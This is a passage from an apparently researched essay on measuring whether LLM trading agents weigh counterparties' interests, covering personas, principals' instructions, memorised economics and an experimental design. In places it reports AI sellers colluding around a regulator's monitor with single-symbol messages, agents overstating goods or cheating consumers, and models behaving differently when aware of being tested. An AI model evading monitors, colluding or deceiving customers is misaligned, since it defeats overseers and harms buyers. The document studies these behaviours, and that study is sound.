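| Bard | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 7% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude | 0% | 23% | 38% |

Across all the games, changing the persona made 2 to 2.5 times as much difference as changing the model. The selfish and unselfish personas also differed far more than selfish and unselfish people did. The gap was 43 percentage points between ChatGPT-4's two personas, but two points between the selfish and unselfish women. People who keep nearly everything in one game may still feel obliged to repay trust in another. The model applies its one-word persona to every game, so the result looks more like acting than like a selfish or unselfish person's ordinary behaviour.

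The experiment probably overstates how much a persona matters in a market. The words "selfish" and "unselfish" nearly spell out the expected behaviour, and each model played both sides of every game. The models also played without personas first, so they may have exaggerated the contrast with their earlier choices. The personas' effects were also inconsistent. The selfish Claude sent 20% of its points in the one-round game and 66% in the first round of a six-round game, but only 18% when a die roll could end the game early.

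### Occupations, answer formats and a cowboy

Wang and colleagues studied personas that have no obvious connection with generosity. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation, and then had them play four standard games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. The persona produced a statistically significant change in 35.7% of 280 comparisons. Occupations did so in 48.3% of cases and the other personas in 26.3%. (These figures count how often there was a detectable change, and a detectable change can be small.)

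Personas mattered most when the model set the lowest offer it would accept in an ultimatum game (51.8% of comparisons) and least when it contributed to a common pot (12.5%). This variation makes it hard to use such games to assign a model a fixed degree of fairness.

The same personas had no detectable effect on how consistently the models made 25 budget decisions in any of 112 comparisons. A persona apparently changes a model's goals but not how coherently it pursues them, so error is a poor explanation for persona effects, at least in these games.

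The models' decisions also changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons when Wang and colleagues offered a list of 21 options instead of a free choice of number. Multiple-choice questions presumably don't alter how much a model cares about other people, and some effects of personas may be just as superficial. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to leave out personas unless they want to study them.

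Anthropic's Project Deal is the main evidence against a large effect of the role prompt. Participants told Claude how to bargain for them. One wanted to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler", while another asked it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on how much buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. The choice of model had a clearer effect than the instructions.

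The agents followed at least some of their users' instructions. When one participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept it up through a whole negotiation over a bicycle. A likelier explanation for the null result is that the friendly and aggressive agents had much the same job, which was to get their users a good deal at around the prices they had named. The personas in the sharing games changed the job itself. So did Agrawal and colleagues' threat from the chief executive, which made the average price a condition of survival and had a large effect on prices. The null result is still weak evidence, because there were only 69 participants and they chose their own instructions.

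Small changes in wording can also matter without changing the official goal, as Fish and colleagues' sentence about undercutting showed.

### Loyalty to the principal

Suppose Elena hires a broker to sell her flat. A buyer offers $200,000, and the broker suspects the buyer would go to $210,000. Accepting the lower offer because the buyer seems nice would mean being generous with Elena's money. Holding out for $210,000 wouldn't show that the broker was selfish or liked the buyer any less, since the extra $10,000 would go to Elena.

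The same defence applies to language-model agents, which earn no commission. In the metal market, every dollar that a seller agent takes from a buyer goes to the company it represents. A weight of zero on the buyer's payoff would look like selfishness in a person trading on their own account, but here it means that the agent puts its principal's interests ahead of a stranger's, as the principal asked.

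The 22 traders and the bidders in the sealed auction are less naturally described as loyal, because they have no principal and their prompts describe the profit as their own. Their pursuit of profit still doesn't show that they lack concern for others, because they were obeying researchers who asked for it.

Kindness that follows instructions is no better as evidence of a model's concern for others. If the participant who wanted to seem nice had an agent that gave a colleague a discount, the generosity was the participant's. Erlei and Meub's fairness experts were likewise honest because of their prompt.

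A little arithmetic shows how much an instruction can hide. Take the earlier seller who loses $10 by admitting a defect that would cost the buyer $50, and who does so if w is above 0.2. Now suppose that a profit goal makes each dollar of lost profit count 1 + k times, where k is the pull of the instruction. The seller then admits the defect only if

50 · w > 10 · (1 + k)

If k is 4, the seller admits the defect only if w is above 1. A seller with a w of 0.5 would therefore admit the defect without the goal and conceal it with the goal. A researcher who sees the seller conceal the defect can conclude only that w is at most 0.2 · (1 + k), and nobody has measured k.

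### Which limits does an agent keep?

A good reply to the argument from loyalty is that companies will give their agents profit goals, so customers will have to deal with the agents as instructed, however the agents would behave without those goals. Even with a profit goal, an agent has to decide what it is willing to do for profit. For example, Elena's broker can hold out for $210,000 without hiding the damp in the bedroom wall.

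The inequality partly supports this reply. A seller that admits the defect despite a profit goal has a w of at least 0.2, and more if the instruction makes it favour profit at all, unless it is following a rule or avoiding the risk of getting caught. A profit goal therefore makes restraint stronger evidence of concern and harm weaker evidence of indifference.

The best support for the reply comes from models that behave differently under identical instructions. When BazaarBench's agents were told to exploit other traders, GPT-5.4 often tried to overstate the condition of its goods, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. A buyer would be right to prefer dealing with GPT-5.5, whatever the reason for its restraint.

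Prices are much less informative about limits. In the metal market, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers may have charged a little less than GPT-4.1 sellers under the same prompt, but neither group's prices crossed a moral line. The prompt also asked sellers to balance their margins against the need to close trades, so a seller could follow it by either lowering its ask or holding out. A seller that seems more considerate could just be reading the instructions differently.

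The regulator's warning against collusion in the same market set a limit, but many sellers began by messaging one another about prices anyway. When the monitoring agent gave the sellers its highest collusion score, the program limited their messages to five characters. Sellers often kept messaging with single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which could mean "lower your asks". One GPT-4.1 seller planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Although the arrows are ambiguous and coordination fell on Agrawal and colleagues' measure, these sellers seem to have treated the rule as an obstacle to work around, which a profit goal encourages but does not require.

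The claim that deployed agents will have profit goals is also only partly right. Project Deal's users asked for low prices, but some also wanted to be kind to their colleagues. In Erlei's earlier experiment, many human experts told their models to maximise the total payoff. An instruction only to maximise profit leaves out such wishes, so behaviour under it may poorly predict what agents will do for people who have them.

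### Is a blank objective neutral?

Erlei and Meub's default experts cheated even though their prompt gave them no goal. If that prompt was neutral, the cheating is evidence about the model's own inclinations.

The prompt still suggested a game to be won, partly because Erlei and Meub avoided morally loaded words. This is standard practice in experimental economics, where researchers want people to respond to the payoffs rather than the story. But it removes words like "doctor" and "patient", which imply duties, and leaves "game", "strategy" and "payoff", which suggest that the point is to win.

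Models given no objective have behaved very differently in other experiments. GPT-3 chose the larger total payoff in Horton's games. GPT-4o with no persona gave away $50 of its $100 in all 100 runs of Wang and colleagues' dictator game. ChatGPT-4 returned about a third of its points in the trust game when it could have kept them all. The experts in Erlei and Meub's market were GPT-5.1, a later model, so the difference may be due to the model. It is at least as likely that a model without a goal takes one from the situation, such as sharing in a game about dividing money or exploiting hidden information in a market.

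Even irrelevant details in a role prompt may give an agent a goal. Xie and colleagues gave 53 personas to ChatGPT-4, with names, genders, addresses and other personal details. Those agents typically sent 70% of their points. Ou and colleagues compared this with their own results, in which the model sent about as much when told to be unselfish and about half when given no persona. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which male and female personas could both shift a model's answers in the same direction, as if having any identity mattered more than which one it was.

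A completely neutral market prompt may be impossible. The agent has to know whether it is buying or selling, and both words imply a goal, as GPT-5.4 mini's different habits in the two roles suggest. Calling the agent a trustee or a nurse would push it in another direction, and would be no more neutral than calling it a player.

The default experts' cheating is therefore harder to interpret. When consumers could verify the treatment, an expert would have needed a w of about 0.14 to be honest, provided that nothing in the prompt favoured its own payoff. If the language of games and strategy made that payoff count double, the expert would have needed a w of about 0.29. The cheating would then still be evidence against strong concern for the consumer, but the experts could have had a milder concern.

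## Could the agents be repeating economics they have read?

The agents could be repeating economics they have read, but only in part. Language models have almost certainly read about the famous experiments in economics and can often name them, but remembered results explain little of what the agents did in the markets described so far. The models may also have learned from their reading how a self-interested trader behaves and then acted that way, which is harder to rule out.

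### Four ways reading could shape a trade

A model might recall how people behaved in a published experiment and do the same. It might work out the textbook solution, which often differs from what people do. It might imitate the self-interested traders in economics texts without knowing the solution to any particular game. Or it might recognise that it is in an experiment and act as it thinks a test subject should.

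These possibilities come apart in an ultimatum game over $10.

| What the model does | Its offer | If the experimenter changes the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls how people played | $4 or $5 | It makes much the same offer |
| Applies the textbook solution | The smallest possible amount | It moves to the new solution |
| Plays a self-interested trader | As little as it thinks the other player will take | It still seeks its own gain, perhaps clumsily |
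| Recognises a test | Whatever it thinks the experimenter hopes to see | It depends on how much the new version looks like a test |

An offer of $5 could also come from concern for the other player.

### Agents that agree on a name

The sharpest dispute about memorised results concerns a naming game rather than a market. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a short list, such as F or J. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Over many rounds with changing partners, whole populations settled on one name, which the researchers described as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention.

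Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may already have known how such games end. Data leakage occurs when a test includes material that the model saw in training. An agent that recognised a coordination game and did what the literature describes would produce the same results as one that worked out a convention with its partners.

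To test the models' prior knowledge, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 of them, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified the coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a name that had worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would end up with the same name.

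Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that recognising the game would not have been enough, because an agent could not have learned from any text whether to pick F or J. The models also misread the situation. When asked whether they faced one partner or a whole population, they always answered one partner. They advised sticking with the first name that worked, which would have kept the population divided because different pairs start with different names. A small group that insisted on a new name could also overturn an established one, which should not have happened if the agents were repeating a memorised outcome.

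This is a good defence of the naming game, but it doesn't extend to games with a famous answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this limit for the ultimatum game. In informal trials in early 2024, most of the models they asked gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

Barrie and Törnberg's questions have a weakness too, because a model that can name a game when asked for an analogy did not necessarily think of it while playing. A person who has just split a restaurant bill might also mention game theory if a researcher asked what that reminded them of.

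### When memory is useful and when it misleads

Horton and colleagues worry less about memorisation. They compare two students preparing for an exam on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. The weak student has memorised that both players betray, and gives that answer even if the exam changes the payoffs. The good student has memorised what an equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game. Horton and colleagues think that models are often more like the good student. They also point out that models without a persona chose quite differently from people in sharing games that are almost certainly in the training data.

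Horton and colleagues give a similar answer on performativity, the possibility that agents behave as economic theories describe because they have read the theories. They argue that if a theory is right about people, an agent that has learned it will predict people better.

That reply suits their purpose, which is to learn about humans, but it doesn't help determine whether an agent cares about its counterparty. An agent that shares money because it has read that people share may predict human behaviour very well, but its sharing is poor evidence of concern. Similarly, an agent that overcharges because it has read that firms maximise profit may have no settled attitude to customers.

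In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) had nine models play the ultimatum game with reworded instructions, and kept only the six that could correctly calculate what each player would receive. Compared with people, these models generally had a higher β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, because they offered more than they had to. They had a lower α, because they accepted low offers that people tend to refuse. Ross and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models were reciting answers from the original studies. A model that calculated the payoffs correctly could still have taken its offer from memory.

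These results give little support to the idea that the models are repeating economics they have read, because that idea could also have explained the opposite results. The models made generous offers, as people do in published experiments, and accepted low ones, as in the textbook solution. Had they made stingy offers and refused low ones, a critic could have attributed the offers to the textbook and the refusals to the experiments.

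### Missing a famous answer

Memorised results should help agents most in a famous market. Any of Struski and colleagues' 22 traders that recognised Smith's session could have offered to trade at $2.00 straight away, but prices stayed scattered. This is only moderate evidence against recall, because each agent saw just one of the 22 numbers and may not have recognised the session. The sealed auctions in *Who Should Know What?* provide better evidence. The full list of values and costs is enough to work out the competitive price, yet nine of the ten models traded worse with the list than without it.

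*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 well-known games. The models played alike in competitive games, but how much they cooperated depended on their developer and generation. They were presumably all trained on the same classic papers, so something else in their training probably explains the differences in cooperation. Their similar play in competitive games, however, is what one would expect if they had all learned the same textbook solutions.

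None of this counts against the possibility that the agents learned their style from economics texts. A model can learn that traders maximise profit and still be unable to find an equilibrium, much as a beginner at chess knows that the aim is to win but not how to do it. GPT-5.4's self-defeating one-cent improvements on the best price fit this description.

A model might haggle hard even if it had never read an economics textbook or paper. Horton and colleagues quote the Book of Proverbs on a buyer who criticizes the goods and then boasts about the purchase. Online reviews and negotiations must contain many more such examples.

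### Training a selfish agent and a moral one

Training on a small amount of text can change how a model plays. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be moral, using 400 examples for each. Every example was a prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each example included the right answer, which was calculated with a formula, and the reasoning that led to it.

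The self-interested formula counts only the points that the agent expects to earn. The moral formula is

M = ½ · (points I expect to earn) + ½ · (points I would earn if the other player acted as I do)

It follows Kant's idea that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow. Both halves are about the agent's own points, so even a perfectly trained moral agent would have a w of zero. It would cooperate because of what would happen to it if everyone betrayed.

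Lu and colleagues tested the agents on the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. The table gives averages over six versions of each game.

| Decision | People | Untrained GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
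| Cooperates after the other has cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Shares the proceeds in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The self-interested agent changed most clearly in its response to cooperation, which it had practised. In other situations it was not very self-interested. It shared the proceeds in the trust game 55% of the time, although keeping them would always have left it with more. In the most unequal version of the ultimatum game, it never accepted 15 points, even though refusing left it with 10.

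The agent also always cooperated when it moved first. In one version, it did so even though its stated expectations implied that betrayal would earn it about 50 points and cooperation about 28. Lu and colleagues suspect that their selection of training examples caused this mistake. The agent seems to have learned some moves from one game more than a goal it could apply to other games.

The researchers then put pairs of these agents into Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, with three runs for each pairing and prompt.

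| Sellers | Average price with P1 | Average price with P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Self-interested | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Moral | $1.64 | $1.44 |

Training for self-interest lowered prices, which is evidence against reading a high price as a sign of learned selfishness. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in the games, also charged customers the most. One possible reason is that it has learned to behave differently in each setting, sharing in games about sharing and pursuing profit in a shop. But the pricing prompt also included an instruction to seek profit, so the contrast doesn't prove this.

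The moral sellers' low prices are not evidence of concern for customers either. A moral seller considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, which gives it a reason to raise its price, because both earn more when both charge more. By the market's demand formula, two sellers with the moral goal would charge about $1.71 if they considered only the current period. The trained sellers charged less than that under both prompts, and less than the competitive price of $1.47 under P2. Something other than the formula must have influenced them, perhaps a loose association between being moral and charging low prices.

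This kind of extra training, called fine-tuning, can also set a model's preferences quite precisely. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to have specific levels of risk aversion, and its investment choices closely matched those targets.

Lu and colleagues' most suggestive result is that, without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in these games, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, while GPT-4o nearly always did. The first two models are specialised for reasoning in science, mathematics and coding, but all three were presumably trained on much the same economics. Training a model to find correct answers may therefore do more to make it self-interested than economics texts do.

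### Does studying economics make a model selfish?

As a human parallel, Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes. Students choose their subject, so such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of who chooses to take them. With language models, researchers could train one copy on economics texts and another on equally difficult texts about something else, then compare how the two treat buyers. None of the experiments described so far did this.

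Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to testing this in *Reasoning Like an Economist*. They trained a small model on 1,800 problems about game theory, logic and common errors in economic decisions. The model then played games more in line with game theory, although it had never practised against another player.

But Zhou and colleagues scored these games by how often two copies of the model reached a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that neither player can improve on alone. Reaching an equilibrium isn't necessarily selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma it means mutual betrayal, but in the naming game it means agreeing on a name, which benefits both players. The experiment is good evidence that training a model on economics problems can change how it behaves towards others, but it doesn't show whether the change is for the worse.

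### Suspecting a test

An agent that suspects a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites some evidence of better behaviour, from research in which models gave away more in the dictator and ultimatum games when the instructions mentioned that a third party would observe their choices. People often do the same, so the models could be repeating even this from what they have read.

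*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched what models wrote while working on tasks that they could cheat on, and found that they rarely mentioned being in a test. They may have noticed more often, because a model can notice a test without writing so. The paper also cites Anthropic research in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some scenarios after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Neither result is about trading, but they are a reason to suspect that an agent's good conduct in a simulated market may not last outside it.

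When researchers ask them to, leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. But as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, their answers don't show whether they had recognised the test while responding to the original prompt.

The prompt for Erlei and Meub's default experts described an experiment, so they didn't have to guess that they were in one, and they still cheated. Being watched evidently did not restrain them, but knowing that it was a game may have made cheating easier.

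### Checking for memorised answers

Changing the payoffs is the most useful check, because an agent should respond to the change only if it is weighing the payoffs rather than reciting what it has read. In one of Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, returning the other player's cooperation takes 45 points from the agent and gives the other player 35, so cooperating requires a w of about 1.3. In another, the agent loses 5 points and the other player gains 55, so a w of about 0.1 is enough. People cooperated 15% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second, while GPT-4o cooperated 90% and 98% of the time.

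Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was applying a fixed rule of cooperating when possible, but very strong concern for the other player would produce the same behavior. To tell the two apart, the experiment would have needed versions in which cooperation required an even greater sacrifice and achieved even less.

Disguising a question's setting can show whether a model remembers that particular question. Horton and colleagues used a question from a 1986 survey, in which a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of people surveyed called the increase unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 various political personas and asked it to judge the increase. Then they translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten new versions of the story, such as a bakery charging more for bread before a holiday, and ten more that were meant to change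 the answers.

In general, personas on the left still judged the increases less fair than personas on the right, though the translations blurred some positions in between. GPT-4 was therefore not just reproducing the snow-shovel example. It could still have been drawing on the many texts that describe what socialists and libertarians think of price rises. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that any disguise can hide the structure of a game. They would prefer a game that nobody has written about, but admit that inventing one worth studying is difficult.

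Trivial changes in how a choice is presented can affect a model's decisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods in sets of 25 decisions. Its choices were more consistent than people's, but they became much less consistent when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the model could buy exactly the same things. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different place in a list could change how much a model favoured it. Either reliance on a familiar format or confusion would explain such shifts.

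Researchers can easily ask a model to name the experiment, and the answer is more informative when they compare it with the model's behaviour. If agents that can name Smith's market trade no differently from agents that cannot, recall is probably not driving their trades.

The last check is to compare a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. A base model has only learned to predict text, so if reading alone produced self-interested traders, base models should also predict selfish traders. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared how well base models and the assistants made from them predicted what people did next in hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The base models nearly always predicted better. The gap grew in newer models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16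 in Qwen3.5.

These differences are small, and the experiments cover far more than trade. But the results show that assistants do not simply repeat the human behaviour they have read about. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites human shortcuts, which would fit the selfish play of o3-mini and o4-mini. A base model would make a poor trader because it has not learned to follow instructions. Researchers could instead show it the record of a market so far and see what price it predicts the next seller will ask.

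## What design would separate concern from self-interest, obedience and error?

A good design would give an agent the same chance to help a buyer many times, changing one feature of the situation each time. Concern, self-interest, obedience and error can all lead the agent to help. Its behavior should change differently depending on which of these is the cause when the buyer's benefit grows, when the buyer turns out to be a script, or when the principal asks for something else. Language models suit this test better than people do because an experimenter can start every version in a fresh conversation, so the agent has no memory of its earlier answers and no reason to stay consistent with them.

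### Five errors in a restaurant list

In this invented example, a seller agent has sold a digital list of restaurants for $100, and the payment is final. It then finds five errors in the list. A data service that can fix them charges $1 for the first correction, $3 for the second, and then $5, $7 and $9. Each correction is worth $10 to the buyer, and the agent keeps whatever it does not spend.

The rising fees let the agent choose how much of its gain to give up. An agent that puts weight w on the buyer's payoff finds a correction worthwhile if the fee is below w × $10. If w is 0.4, the weight Erlei and Meub's experts needed to be honest when there was no institution, the agent pays the $1 and $3 fees and stops. It would make only the first correction if w were 0.2, and all five if w were 1.

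Next, the experimenter removes the selfish reasons for helping. The buyer will never trade with this agent again, cannot leave a rating and cannot ask for a refund. The prompt has to state this plainly, as the one in *Who Should Know What?* does with the line "This is the only round." It also has to state the fees and how much each correction is worth to the buyer, because an agent that lacks this information could seem indifferent to the buyer.

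The experimenter should then vary the fee and the benefit separately, because an agent that habitually fixes whatever is cheap would respond only to the fee. If each correction is worth $20 to the buyer, the agent with a w of 0.4 makes four. If each is worth $10 but the fees double, it makes only one.

In another version, the buyer is a short script that places test orders and belongs to nobody. Its account still gains $10 for each correction, but no one will ever use the account. A simple script is better than a second language model because the agent might care about other AI systems. An agent that pays for just as many corrections in this version is probably not paying for the buyer's sake.

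Finally, the design varies the principal's instructions. In the basic version, the principal says it has no preference about how many errors the agent corrects. This is safer than leaving the objective blank, as it was for Erlei and Meub's default experts. In two further versions, the principal asks the agent to keep costs down or to treat the buyer generously.

### What five kinds of agent would do

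The table gives the number of corrections that five imaginary agents would make. The reputation-seeker cares only about its own money, including future profits. The obedient agent also earns as much as it can, unless its principal asks for generosity. The rule-follower always corrects only the two wrong phone numbers, which are the cheapest errors to fix. The erring agent picks a number from zero to five at random. In the last two rows, the instruction makes the caring agent give double weight to its own dollars or to the buyer's.

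| Version | Caring (w = 0.4) | Reputation-seeker | Obedient | Rule-follower | Erring (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Corrections worth $20 to the buyer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Fees doubled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Buyer is a script that nobody owns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Each correction brings $4 of future profit | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Principal asks for low costs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
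| Principal asks for generosity | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The caring agent can be identified only by comparing rows, because its help grows with the buyer's benefit and disappears when there is nobody to benefit. In the basic version, it behaves exactly like the rule-follower. When corrections bring future profit, the reputation-seeker, the obedient agent and the rule-follower each make two corrections, so a market with repeat customers reveals little about their motives.

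Further versions could vary the buyer's starting wealth to separate different kinds of concern. An inequity-averse agent would do less for a buyer who started out much richer than itself, while an agent with a fixed w would ignore the buyer's wealth. The experimenter should also retell the story with other goods and numbers, to guard against answers memorized from training data.

### Mistakes that look like kindness

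The erring agent has no goal, yet it makes more corrections than the caring agent in the basic version. Every result therefore needs a random baseline, like the zero-intelligence traders in the double auction.

Smaller amounts of error can also mislead. A purely selfish agent that picks at random one time in five makes half a correction on average and looks slightly kind, because it cannot make fewer than zero corrections. The experimenter can fix this by adding options that harm the buyer, such as deleting correct entries for a small payment, so that random choices hurt the buyer about as often as they help.

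Before each decision, the agent should answer questions about what every option would give to both sides and whether it will meet the buyer again. It should also face some choices that affect nobody else, such as whether to receive $10 or $5. An agent that often takes the $5 has either misunderstood the choice or does not prefer more money to less, in which case giving money to a buyer is no sacrifice. This lack of preference is a difficulty with language models because their earnings are usually just a number in a prompt. The estimate of w means little unless the model tends to choose the larger amount when nobody else is affected.

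The format of the question also matters. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods fairly among several people. The models rarely found the division that minimised inequality. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose the fairest division from a menu, they consistently preferred the equal one. A model that seems not to value equality may simply be bad at working out an equal division. The restaurant seller should therefore get a menu with the payoffs already calculated.

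### Estimating concern and error together

Real agents would be mixtures of the five types. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, describe a way to estimate an agent's preferences and its mistakes from the same set of choices. Apart from a scaling factor, and with simpler letters, they assume that an agent ranks outcomes by

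U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + g · E

Here X is what the agent earns, Y is what its partner earns, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and g are for money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to one. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. The altruism weight a divides the agent's interest in money between itself and its partner. If only money matters to the agent, then w = a / (1 − a), so a = 1/2 gives w = 1.

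An agent that never erred would always choose the option with the highest U. Abels and colleagues instead give every option some probability. In its simplest form, for a choice among n options, their rule is

P(option) = (1 − ε) · e^(λ · U(option)) / S + ε / n

where S is the sum of e^(λ · U) over all the options. The precision λ (lambda) measures how closely the agent's choices follow U, and the lapse rate ε (epsilon) is the share of choices that it makes completely at random.

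The two kinds of error depend differently on the gap in U between options. An agent with a λ of 1 and no lapses picks the better of two options 73% of the time if that option is ahead by one unit of U, and 99% of the time if it is ahead by five. An agent with a lapse rate of 10% picks the worse option at least 5% of the time, however large the gap. In the restaurant example, a higher w would move the point at which the agent stops paying for corrections, while errors would make that point less sharp.

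The full method also allows for agents that tend to repeat their last action, give less weight to later rewards, or sometimes look only one round ahead. Abels and colleagues applied it to three mid-sized models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three two-player games, in which players contribute to a shared pot, try to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a resource that can run out.

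Each game had 500 randomly generated scenarios that differed in the number of rounds, the players' starting wealth, the returns, the environmental stakes and the partner's behaviour. The partner followed a scripted rule disclosed in the prompt, so a model was less likely to mispredict what the partner would do. The models played 100 of these scenarios ten times each. The repetitions help to measure error, since an agent with firm preferences and no errors would give the same answer every time.

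Without any persona, all three models looked much less altruistic in the games than in a separate set of 15 tasks, most of them taken from earlier research on people. Their altruism weight, w, was close to zero in the games but about one in the tasks, meaning that they gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own. They also earned more for themselves in the final round of the games than their answers in the tasks predicted, so poor planning cannot fully explain the difference. They gave almost no weight to inequality in either setting.

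This result casts doubt on the restaurant-list test, which is itself a single isolated choice. An agent could be generous there but ruthless in a market where its payoff also depends on what others do. The test would be more convincing as an ordinary step in a longer market, after the agent had searched, haggled and been paid. However, the models may have been selfish in the games for another reason. Their prompts included the exact rule the partner followed, and a model may give little weight to a partner that looks like a program.

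Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities. Personas that put all the weight on the agent's own money produced an average altruism weight of 0.05 in the games, and those that put it all on the partner's money produced 0.93. Finer differences between instructions had less effect. Personas meant to give money a weight of one third produced 0.47, and those meant to give it one half produced 0.48. A persona that put all the weight on the environment had an environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, but only 0.42 in the one about a shared resource. Muse followed its personas less closely than the other two models.

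Allowing for errors improved the estimates' predictions of choices that had not been used to fit them. Estimates fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent would pursue its persona perfectly. An agent's choices in one situation can therefore help predict its choices in another, even when nobody knows its instructions.

But the method may not separate preference from error correctly, because both can explain the same choices. An agent that contributes little may care little about its partner, or it may have failed to look ahead. Abels and colleagues also assumed that large errors are unlikely, so the method tends to attribute choices to preferences unless they clearly point to mistakes. Each game and each persona was worded in only one way, so it is unclear how much the estimates depend on phrasing.

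### Caring about the buyer, or following a rule for everyone

The rule-follower in the invented example is easy to spot because it always makes the same two corrections. A rule that is harder to detect is to act as one would want everyone to act, an idea that Lu and colleagues built into their moral agent. A seller with this rule corrects more errors when corrections are worth more to the buyer, because it would want the same in the buyer's place. It may also do nothing for a buyer that is a script, since it could never be in the script's place. Its behavior therefore looks like a caring agent's in all these versions.

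In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) found a way to separate the two motives in people. Their 453 participants in Toulouse, most of them economics students, each made 40 anonymous choices about whether to take a gain that would cost another participant money. Across 20 sets of payoffs, the gain ranged from 5 to 50 units and the other person's loss from 10 to 215, with each unit worth 2.5 euro cents. The other person had no say, and the two never dealt with each other again. Participants had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before they could choose.

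Some participants read that they were sellers deciding whether to sell a defective good to a buyer, while others saw the options labelled only X and Y. In some rounds, the instructions also told participants that they had an equal chance of being the one who chose or the one who might lose. In other rounds, the instructions said only that the participant was the one choosing. Chance assigned the roles in both cases, so the reminder made no difference to anyone's payoff.

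A person who cares about the buyer's loss should choose the same way with or without the reminder. A person who asks what would happen if everyone acted this way has more reason to refuse after it, because the reminder brings to mind the possibility of being the buyer. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe express this with a formula. If G is the seller's gain and L is the buyer's loss, a person who has read the reminder sells when

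G − κ · L ≥ β · (G + L)

As in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, β is the dislike of being ahead. The new weight κ (kappa) is the strength of the universal rule, and it applies only when there is a reminder. Suppose the seller gains 15 and the buyer loses 30. With the average estimates for the neutral wording, a β of 0.194 and a κ of 0.258, the right-hand side is about 8.7. Without the reminder, the left-hand side is 15, which is larger, so the person sells. With the reminder, the left-hand side falls to about 7.3, which is smaller, so the person refuses.

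Among participants who made the choices both ways, the reminder reduced the share of selfish choices from 44% to 29% under the neutral wording and from 58% to 40% under the market wording. The market wording itself made people more selfish, lowering the estimated β from 0.194 to 0.099 (equivalent to reducing w from about 0.24 to 0.11), but had no clear effect on κ. These estimates leave out participants who never changed an answer after the reminder. If calling someone a seller can halve their measured concern, a test of language models should also include a version without the words "buyer" and "seller".

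The reminder may also strengthen ordinary concern by making people imagine the buyer's loss more vividly. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe assume that participants did not think about swapping roles until the instructions mentioned it. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme and point out that, if anything, it makes their estimate of the universal rule too low.

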